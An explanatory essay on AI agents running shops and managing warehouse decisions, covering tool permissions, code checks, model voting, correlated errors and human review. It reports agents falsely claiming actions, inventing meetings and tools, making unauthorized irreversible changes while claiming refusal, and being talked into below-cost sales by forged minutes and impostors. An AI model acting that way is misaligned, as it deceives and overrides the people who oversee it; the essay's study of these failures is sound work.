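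Giving a model tools to act removes the person who would otherwise carry out its decisions and might notice a mistake. It also allows the model's account to differ from what happened. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-management software, describes an agent that claims to have issued a refund without calling the refund tool and another that applies a coupon to the wrong account. Andon's agent Vendo made similar errors when it took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it lost track of several orders, noted items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. An employer can prevent such false notes by having the ordering system, not the model, record the orders.

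A missing tool can cause trouble too. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon's founders recall a simulation in which a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided to close its vending business. The simulation gave it no way to do so, so the $2 daily fee continued, and the agent reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime.

### "Never sell below cost"

A shop can write "never sell below cost" in its model's instructions. The model receives this rule along with customers' messages, and a customer can claim to be a loyal buyer, promise publicity or say that the manager has approved an exception. If the model refuses 99% of such attempts and there are 300 a month, about three succeed, and customers who find an argument that works will use it again.

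The shop can instead build the rule into the tool that sets prices, so that the tool looks up the item's cost and rejects any lower price. A customer may still persuade the model to try selling a $60 cube for $10, but the tool returns an error every time because it only compares the price with the cost.

This protection has gaps. If the model can edit the recorded cost, a customer can persuade it to do that first. "Cost" must also be defined exactly, because a cube bought for $60 plus $12 delivery loses money if it sells for $65, and a tool that counts only the $60 will accept that price. The model can still give the cube away as a prize, refund the buyer or hand out store credit, unless those tools have limits too. It can also promise the low price in a chat message. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may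 say.

A rule against selling below cost can also block a good decision, since selling milk at a loss on its last day is better than throwing it away. A programmer can add an exception for goods that expire within two days, but not one for "a good reason", because code can only enforce what someone has stated exactly. A requirement like "charge a fair price" therefore has to stay in the model's instructions.

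Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested how much this limitation matters by giving three models 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent should refuse the request in 24 tasks and act after completing the required steps in the other 26. The models had either the airline's policy in their instructions alone or additional code that checked each action. The table gives the share of tasks that each model got right in all four attempts, without and then with the code checks.

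| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that call for refusal | 26 tasks that call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 52% | 75% → 88% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 58% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 44% | 75% → 79% | 23% → 12% |

The code made all three models more reliable at refusing, but it also blocked legitimate actions, and two of the models performed worse overall. It could check only the details of a tool call, while about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern steps such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Better checks might block fewer legitimate actions, since GPT-5.4 wrote these ones and Kang and colleagues were comparing them with their own system, in which a second model reads the conversation. The test also counts a blocked booking as heavily as a forbidden refund. A company that escalates blocked actions loses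 a few minutes on each, which often costs less than one bad refund.

### Project Vend, phase one

The shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office is the best-documented case of an agent whose tools changed while it was running a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase, in which the agent, Claudius, ran the shop for about a month on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

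Claudius could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on the messaging service Slack and change prices at the checkout. It could also email Andon's staff, who restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, posed as the wholesalers.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful substances, but it priced badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without researching the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

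Employees also talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The new policy was only an instruction to itself, and it could still issue discounts.

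On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. After an employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that an LLM can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times. It then recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal.

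Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. A price floor would not have prevented it, but the choice of tools limited the harm, because Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, though it expected better tools and models to fix many of the failures. Anthropic reports the shop's net value only in a chart. The steepest drop came from buying metal cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid.

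### Project Vend, phase two

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers phase two, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with revised instructions. It received a customer-records system, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory display that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so a person had to make every purchase.

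Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering new product requests. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters".

Anthropic prompted Claudius to follow the procedure, so it was still an instruction. Software could enforce part of it by keeping the quoting tool locked until a price search has run, though Claudius could still misread the result. Other researchers have also had success with tracked procedures. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that converts written policies into workflows and steers the agent through the open steps, raised the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points.

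Claudius also got an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius.

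Seymour Cash also gave its rules as instructions, such as a message banning prices with a margin below 50%. Yet according to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart in *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop sold its branded hats at a loss of about 50%, although some of these sales may have come before the message. In the same message, Seymour Cash wrote that revenue of $2,649.20 was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target. A spreadsheet would have given the correct figure of $12,350.80.

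No tool checked for some of the remaining errors. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A simple check could have caught the low wage, but few programmers would have foreseen the need for a rule about onion contracts.

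### What the before-and-after comparison can show

Anthropic gives the changes in discounts, free items, refunds and store credits as proportions, without the underlying numbers or dollar values. It also doesn't state a profit figure in the text. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's charts show heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October to December.

Without the dollar values, the drop in discounts doesn't show that Claudius became less generous. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10 a month, a total of $300. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the total rises to $340 ($40 in discounts and $300 in refunds).

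The improvement can't be credited to the tools alone, because Anthropic also changed the model, the instructions and the procedures, and kept adjusting all four without clearly separating the phases. Its employees also grew tired of haggling, and Andon bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to sell some of the cubes at a profit. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, with similar customers. The tools and procedures very probably helped, because a model that sees the purchase cost has less need to guess, but how much they helped is unknown.

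Andon's founders told Latent Space in 2026 that even newer models quote overly low prices less often, and that the agents can now buy from Amazon themselves. In one case Seymour Cash ordered Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after completing the purchase. If the checkout software had required Seymour Cash's approval, Claudius could not have completed the purchase without it.

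### Similar agents in other offices

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon set up a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes two versions. In the first, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reporter had to approve each purchase. In the second, the agent, Claudius, ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its boss, and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Its starting balance was $1,000.

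The approval step did not stop orders for a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which arrived and went to staff for free. The $80 limit would have stopped the PlayStation, but it applied only to single orders, so twelve $80 orders could still total $960. Most importantly, neither control applied to prices. A journalist persuaded the first version to drop all prices to zero by citing an invented company rule. Another deceived the second version with forged minutes showing that the board had suspended all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash demanded confirmation but then gave in. A minimum price in the checkout software would have made the forgery useless.

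The journalists were trying to break the system, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than its public one, so ordinary customers would probably do less damage.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI and related companies. The agents used six different models and served more than 500 users, with over $14,000 in sales. The machines probably include Anthropic's, since some messages carry Claudius's shop name, so the report is probably not independent of Project Vend. The agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to, and none made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly intervened.

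In the most expensive case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold store credit at $1 for every $50, and one customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent later estimated the cost of its Happy Hour orders at $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon for guidance, then cancelled the orders. A checkout that refused to issue credit below face value would have prevented the credit sale.

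Andon did stop some errors because the agents lacked the tool for the final step. An impostor copied the Slack profile of an Andon employee and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not tell the two accounts apart because the software showed it only people's names. No order went out, because a person had to complete the purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms.

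A company shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its permissions. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. The tool did not exist, but when questioned, the agent supplied a name and a list of inputs for it.

### Does every new tool add a way to fail?

Each new tool can introduce errors, because a model may pick the wrong tool, enter the wrong values or misread the result. A longer list of tools also takes up more of the model's context window. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured some of these effects by changing the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Adding a fake tool to the list lowered its success rate by about five percentage points, and removing a tool lowered it by about as much. Making a useful tool's description misleading did the most harm.

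The objection is stronger for tools that take actions. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models 2,128 times in simulated customer-service and IT software and compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorized, irreversible changes. One task required approval from an advisory board before a change. At least one model from each of the six families tested made the change without approval, at rates from 1 in 16 runs to 12 in 16. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model, did so in 5 of 32 runs. One model family made the change while stating that it had refused, so its messages alone would not have revealed the damage.

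No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a single clean trial proves little. One trial of Opus 4.6 would miss the problem 84% of the time. More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, 1 of 20 for Opus 4.6 against 7 of 20 for the weakest model. Khurdi treats the Opus result as exploratory, and developers have since released stronger models.

The results support the objection. The software accepted a change that the board had not approved, so the rule held only if the model followed it. But if the tool had checked for the board's approval, none of the models could have used it to make the change. A tool for acting is worth adding if the errors it prevents would do more harm than those it creates, and a built-in check reduces the harm it does. The employer should decide which tools to add, since Andon's founders have found that models are bad at judging which tools they need.

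### Permissions in the warehouse

Two quantities should determine whether a model may act alone: the cost of an error and how easily someone can undo it. They combine in the average loss per error, L, which counts whatever damage remains after correction. If p is the chance of an error, c the share of errors that an approver catches, and a the cost of the approver's time, then approval pays for itself when

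p × c × L > a

Suppose the warehouse's approver catches half of all errors and costs $1 a minute. An error costs $100 in both regular and first orders, but the error rate is 1 in 140 for regular products and 2 in 10 for first orders, as before. Errors in leave and shift decisions cost $300 on average, but the cost depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. Suppose half of these decisions take effect more than two days later, when an error costs only $50 because there is time to change the rota, and half take effect sooner, when an error costs $550.

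| Decision | Number a week | Chance of error | Loss per error | Approval saves | Approval costs | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders | 140 | 0.7% | $100 | $0.36 | $3 | Acts alone |
| First orders | 10 | 20% | $100 | $10 | $3 | Acts after approval |
| Leave and shifts, over two days ahead | 24 | 2% | $50 | $0.50 | $4 | Acts alone |
| Leave and shifts, within two days | 24 | 2% | $550 | $5.50 | $4 | Acts after approval |
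| Written warnings | 2 | 2% | $10,000 | $100 | $30 | Drafts only |

If the model acted alone on everything, the expected loss would be $988 a week. With these permissions, the expected loss falls to $556, and the approver's time adds $186, for a total of $742. If the approver catches fewer than about 36% of the errors in the short-notice leave decisions, requiring his approval for them costs more than it saves.

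The model should not have a tool for sending warnings to employees, even one that waits for approval. Khurdi distinguishes actions that the software can't reverse, such as sending a message, from actions where someone can reset the record but not undo the act, such as making a change without authorization. A wrongful warning is both, because the company can remove the letter from the file, but the employee has already read it.

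The formula works with averages, so the warehouse also needs fixed limits in the ordering software to prevent rare, expensive errors, such as an order with two extra zeros. A limit of $2,000 per order would still allow 150 orders totaling $300,000 in a week. If the warehouse normally spends $40,000 a week, it can add a weekly limit of $50,000, above which orders wait for a person's approval. It also needs a limit on repeat orders for the same product, because if nobody records a delivery, the model could order the same tape every morning and stay within its budget each time.

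A model's read access also needs limits, even though looking something up changes nothing. A model that can read medical notes and message staff may disclose the notes by mistake, and nobody can undo that. To decide whether Dana can take Friday off, the model needs only the rota and the number of leave days she has left, so the software should give it access only to those.

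## Checking decisions before they take effect

Permissions and spending limits stop only the decisions that exceed them, and most wrong decisions don't. If the warehouse needs 40 rolls of tape and the model orders 80, the order is still far below a $2,000 limit. To stop it, ordinary code, a second model or a person has to check the decision itself. A company can also run the same case several times, or through several models, and choose the decision by vote.

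### What each kind of check can find

Code can check any rule that someone has stated exactly. After the model changes the rota, a program can confirm that every shift still has six packers and that nobody works two shifts at once. It can also flag any order for more than three times the usual quantity. The program applies these rules the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. But it misses errors its author didn't foresee, and it can't determine whether Omar has a good reason for being late.

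A second model can compare the decision with Omar's explanation and find that the reasons given for dismissing him leave out his daughter's dialysis. But it may misread the explanation in the same way as the model it is checking.

A vote among several runs of one model catches random errors, because the other runs are unlikely to repeat them, but it does not reduce the model's bias. A vote among different models can also catch a mistake that only one of them tends to make.

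| Error | Rule in code | Second model | Vote among runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order has an extra zero | Yes, if a limit on quantity exists | Usually | Yes, if the slip is random |
| The decision overlooks a packer's excuse | No | Often | Only if most runs notice the excuse |
| The model always counts sick leave as lateness | Only if someone wrote a rule for it | Only if it reads the handbook differently | No |
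| The time clock logs punctual arrivals as late | Only by comparison with another record | Only if it sees another record | No |

### How many errors remain

Suppose a share e of the model's decisions are wrong. A share c of these errors are shared blind spots, which the checker misses for the same reason that the model made them. The rest are ordinary errors, and the checker catches a share d of those. The errors that get through are all the shared ones, e × c, plus the ordinary ones that the checker misses, e × (1 − c) × (1 − d). Together they make

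remaining error rate = e[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

In the warehouse, e is 2%. If the checker catches 90% of ordinary errors and has no shared blind spots, 0.2% of decisions are still wrong, or 0.4 a week. If half the errors come from shared blind spots, 1.1% are still wrong, or 2.2 a week. The formula assumes that someone corrects every error the checker catches and the corrections cause no new errors.

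With half of the errors shared, a checker that caught every ordinary error would reduce the remaining rate only from 1.1% to 1%. Cutting the shared portion from half to a quarter, with d still at 90%, would reduce it to 0.65%. A company should therefore look first for a checker that makes different mistakes, and then for one that catches more of the ordinary ones. Project Vend's AI chief executive was a poor choice by this standard because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised.

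The warehouse can estimate how much its checker misses by collecting 100 decisions that later proved wrong and giving each one to the checker ten times. Errors it misses every time are probably blind spots, while errors it sometimes catches are ordinary. The test should use errors the model really made, because errors that staff invent may be easier to spot.

### False alarms

A checker also flags some correct decisions. Of the warehouse's 200 weekly decisions, 196 are correct and 4 are wrong. If the checker flags 5% of the correct decisions and 90% of the wrong ones, it raises on average 9.8 false flags and 3.6 true flags a week. Only about 27% of its flags (3.6 out of 13.4) are then true, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

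The share of a checker's flags that mark real errors depends on how common errors are. For the same checker, this share differs greatly between reorders of regular products and first orders of new ones.

| Decisions | Number a week | Errors | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders | 140 | 1 | 6.95 | 0.9 | 11% |
| First orders | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 82% |
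| Leave and shifts | 48 | 0.96 | 2.35 | 0.86 | 27% |
| All, including warnings | 200 | 4 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 27% |

If the software cancelled every flagged decision, the warehouse would lose almost ten good decisions a week to stop fewer than four bad ones. Having a person review the flags works better. At the approval costs used earlier ($3 for an order, $4 for a leave or shift decision and $30 for a warning), reviewing all the flags costs about $47 a week. If the reviewer corrects every real error among them, this prevents about $889 of the $988 expected weekly loss, or about $445 if half of the errors are shared blind spots. But since nearly three in four flags are false, the reviewer might stop taking them seriously.

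### Do different models make different mistakes?

If three runs each err 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs err. This happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, so voting would cut errors by a factor of 17.

Suppose instead that every run gets the same 1% of cases wrong, and that independent errors account for the rest of the 2%. Three votes then leave an error rate of about 1.03%, and more votes cannot bring it below 1%. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how often models are wrong about the same cases.

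Language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on Helm, against 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

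The researchers then had the best model from each company grade the others, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A checker weaker than the model it checks will therefore reject many correct answers.

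Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms ranked the applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model, and interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3% would have been left out (0.75^20). Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor fits for the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't rely on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

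Newer models give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs with a known preferred answer. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

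The mathematics of averages explains why correlated votes add so little. According to a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), correlation ρ makes the variance of the average of n votes 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent votes. The n votes are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

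With the same correlation, a judge that errs in 8% of all cases would also err in about 60% of the cases that another of these models gets wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If it checked that model's decisions, it would catch only about 40% of the errors. At that rate, a second model would reduce the warehouse's error rate from 2% to 1.2%. This is only a rough guide, because judging pairs of answers differs from checking stock orders.

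An older, weaker model can be a more independent checker, but its independence is of little use if it is often wrong. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open models, which were right 66% of the time and whose errors correlated with those of the leading models at only 0.07. By the same kind of calculation, a small model would catch about 57% of a leading model's errors but would also dispute about a third of its correct answers.

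Running one model again adds even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, and a majority of three almost never beat a single run. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, measured on a hidden score that Li and Hai assume lies behind each vote. Under their assumptions, the error rate of an endlessly large committee whose members are each right with probability p is

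Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are 98% accurate and have a correlation of 0.6, this gives 0.4%, more than three times the 0.12% from just three independent votes. It is also well below the 1% in the example where some cases mislead every run. The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how errors overlap, so an employer has to measure the overlap on its own decisions.

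Two further results suggest that the problem isn't limited to one kind of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from one small model were worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models were worth about 1.7. If a model always orders 120 boxes of tape when the warehouse needs 100, averaging 30 of its answers still gives 120.

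Voting can still be useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because the company can require more than a simple majority for the risky decision. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold by the cost of errors reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and that allowing for shared errors reduced them by another 3%. For a written warning, the warehouse could require three different models to agree and send any split vote to a person. If each model were wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, about 6% of votes would be split. If their errors were correlated, fewer votes would be split, and a unanimous vote would be weaker evidence that the warning is deserved.

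### How errors spread between agents

Teams of agents that divide up the work can also include checks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a coordinator that cross-checked the members' work, and others debated until they agreed. In the "independent" teams, members worked separately and software joined their results without comparing them.

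Error amplification was 17.2 times in the independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced, and don't count wrong results. The independent teams failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of a single agent. Those teams never voted, so their results are not evidence against voting.

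Cross-checking and debate cut factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the checkers had definite numbers to compare. Yet teams with a coordinator completed no more tasks overall than single agents. One reason is that Kim, Gu and colleagues limited each team to the same total amount of text as a single agent, so checking left less text for the work itself. A company that pays for checking in addition to the original work avoids much of this loss.

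The results also varied with the task. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. Success fell from 57% to 28% in a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. In a warehouse, separate agents could look up a product's demand, price and delivery time, but they would do badly at drawing up a rota, because moving one packer changes the choices for everyone else.

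In a chain of agents, a claim such as a supplier's delivery time should be checked before other agents plan around it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that when an error was planted in the first agent's instructions, the agents in a chain adopted it one after another. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the connections between agents affect safety, reports that larger models tend to defer to earlier answers and rarely correct them. A checker should therefore reach its own decision before it sees the one it is checking.

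### A million steps without an error

Models often share errors, so the best-known success of voting needs explaining. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

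The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. The call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

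If each answer is wrong with probability e, and the wrong answers all agree, the chance that the wrong one gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − e) / e)^k)

Suppose e is 1 in 1,000, roughly the error rate of the model's shorter answers. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves is practically zero. With a lead of two votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a million, and the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the success rate rises to 99.9%.

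Voting worked in the puzzle only because the errors were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Li and Hai found the opposite when they reran models on their questions. The difference is probably because the model could apply the strategy in the puzzle and its errors were slips, whereas a model that believes a false fact or misreads a rule will do so again in the next run. Even in the puzzle, a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 votes. Discarding odd-looking answers removed many of the repeated errors.

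The puzzle also had several features that made voting possible. Each step was so small that the right answer was by far the most common one. The call contained every fact it needed, so the runs could not all go wrong because of the same missing record. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the software could count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they limit their claim to carrying out a plan, not devising one.

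Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

### Which managerial decisions can a company cut up?

A managerial decision suits this method if someone can break it into small questions that each have one right answer, and if a fixed rule combines the answers. Applying the lateness rule nearly meets these conditions. For each late arrival, the model reads the packer's message and decides whether the reason is on the list of excused reasons. Code then counts the unexcused late arrivals and compares the total with the limit.

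Suppose a packer has five late arrivals and the model classifies each reason correctly 99% of the time. All five classifications are then right in about 95% of cases. Taking the majority answer from three independent runs on each reason raises this to about 99.85%. If the runs share half of their errors, it rises only to about 97.5%. The company can reduce the shared errors by making the list clearer, for example by stating whether a late bus counts.

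Parts of other decisions can also be checked by comparing several runs of the model. In a reorder, the model can read the supplier's emails and extract the new delivery date, while code does the arithmetic. In hiring, the model can establish whether an applicant has a forklift licence and can work on Saturdays, but agreement between runs can't confirm whether she will be a good packer. Deciding whether to enter a new market involves even fewer questions that can be checked this way.

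Some decisions are hard to split into separate steps but easy to check once finished. The steps of drawing up a staff rota depend on each other, but code can quickly check the complete rota for empty shifts, missing rest days and shifts assigned to people on leave.

Splitting a decision into small questions also has a drawback, because no single question covers the whole case. Even if the model answers every question about Omar's late arrivals correctly, the rule will still lead to his dismissal.

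### A review in which every sentence is true

Suppose the model writes Dana's half-yearly review: "Dana packed nine parcels wrongly between January and June. In March, a customer complained about a crushed box. She was late twice in May and turned down two extra shifts." It rates her below expectations. Every sentence is true, but the review is unfair because it leaves out relevant facts. Dana packed 12,000 parcels, and the average packer makes 24 mistakes in that many. Her colleagues were late four times on average, and she trained two new packers.

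The review will pass a check by code that compares each number with the records, and a check by a second model that looks for unsupported claims. If Dana's supervisor had asked for "a summary of the problems with Dana's work", several runs would probably produce similar lists, and a vote would confirm them. Every unfair review of this kind is a shared blind spot for a checker that tests sentences one by one, so c in the formula is 100% and the checker removes none of these errors, even if it catches every false sentence.

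Adding more models to a review does not help if they all get the same question. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about software testing, where any number of models still judge the work against a specification that they did not write and can't challenge. The remedy is to check the review against a different question.

To find what the review left out, a second model can read Dana's full record, without seeing the review or the supervisor's request, and list the facts that matter most for her rating. If the list includes her low error rate and her work with the new packers, and the review mentions neither, the checker flags the omission. Every review leaves something out, so this check will raise many false alarms unless the company limits it to facts that could change the rating.

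The company can also check how the same standard would treat other people. Code can put the average next to every figure, so that nine mistakes appear beside the usual 24. The company can have the model rate all thirty employees from records without names, in the same format, and then look for anyone with a better rating than Dana but worse figures.

These checks let software find some of the unfairness, but only when the relevant facts are on record. If the warehouse never records who trains the newcomers, the second model's list will omit that work too, and Dana may be the only person who notices. The company also still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against willingness to work extra shifts.

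## Human oversight

If Dana's supervisor saw her training the new packers, he could correct her review before it goes into her file. People often generalize from cases like this to argue that an AI manager is reliable as long as a person reviews its decisions. This argument depends on five premises.

- The reviewer sees the facts that matter.
- The reviewer has time to consider them.
- The reviewer judges independently of the model's recommendation.
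- The reviewer can overrule the model.
- When the two disagree, the reviewer is usually right.

An error gets through if any one of these five premises fails. If each premise holds for 90% of the model's errors and the failures are independent, the reviewer corrects only about 59% of them (0.9^5). In practice the failures will often coincide, since a hurried reviewer also opens fewer records, and this would raise the figure somewhat.

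### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can catch faulty reasoning but not faulty records, such as the time clock's false late arrivals. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which review works. An AI system reports from time cards that an employee is chronically absent, but the reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave. The reviewer catches the error only because the file contains a fact that the time cards lack.

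Employees can supply missing facts by complaining, but they may complain less about an AI manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do production tasks in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally to evaluation by an AI than by a person. The study does not show that workers fail to report mistakes, and losing pay in a game differs from losing it in a job. Still, a reviewer who hears no complaints shouldn't conclude that the model's decisions are fair.

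### What managers catch in twenty minutes

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how well managers review drafts. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, of whom 813 completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. Within each field, only the stated author varied between managers, and it was an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3 or a human employee named Alex.

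The 713 managers who submitted their reviewed documents caught about 41% of the errors, whoever they thought the author was, even though they were mostly senior people doing a task from their own field. About 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it can't show how much a longer review would help, and a manager who knows the company might notice more than a participant reading about an invented one.

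The warehouse calculations assumed an approver who catches half of all errors, which looks slightly optimistic compared with a catch rate of 41%. Approval of short-notice leave decisions was worthwhile only if the approver caught at least about 36% of errors, so a 41% catch rate would justify it only narrowly.

### Who wrote the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Reviewers with this bias don't judge independently, no matter how many facts they have. In a related study, Wiles and colleagues examined whether managers check the same work less carefully when their company presents the AI as a colleague.

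In the full sample, calling the author an AI employee rather than an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. An effect appeared only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on organization or workflow charts. In this group, the "AI employee" label lowered error-catching by 16%.

The 16% refers to an F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager finds (recall, R) with the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors (precision, P):

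F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

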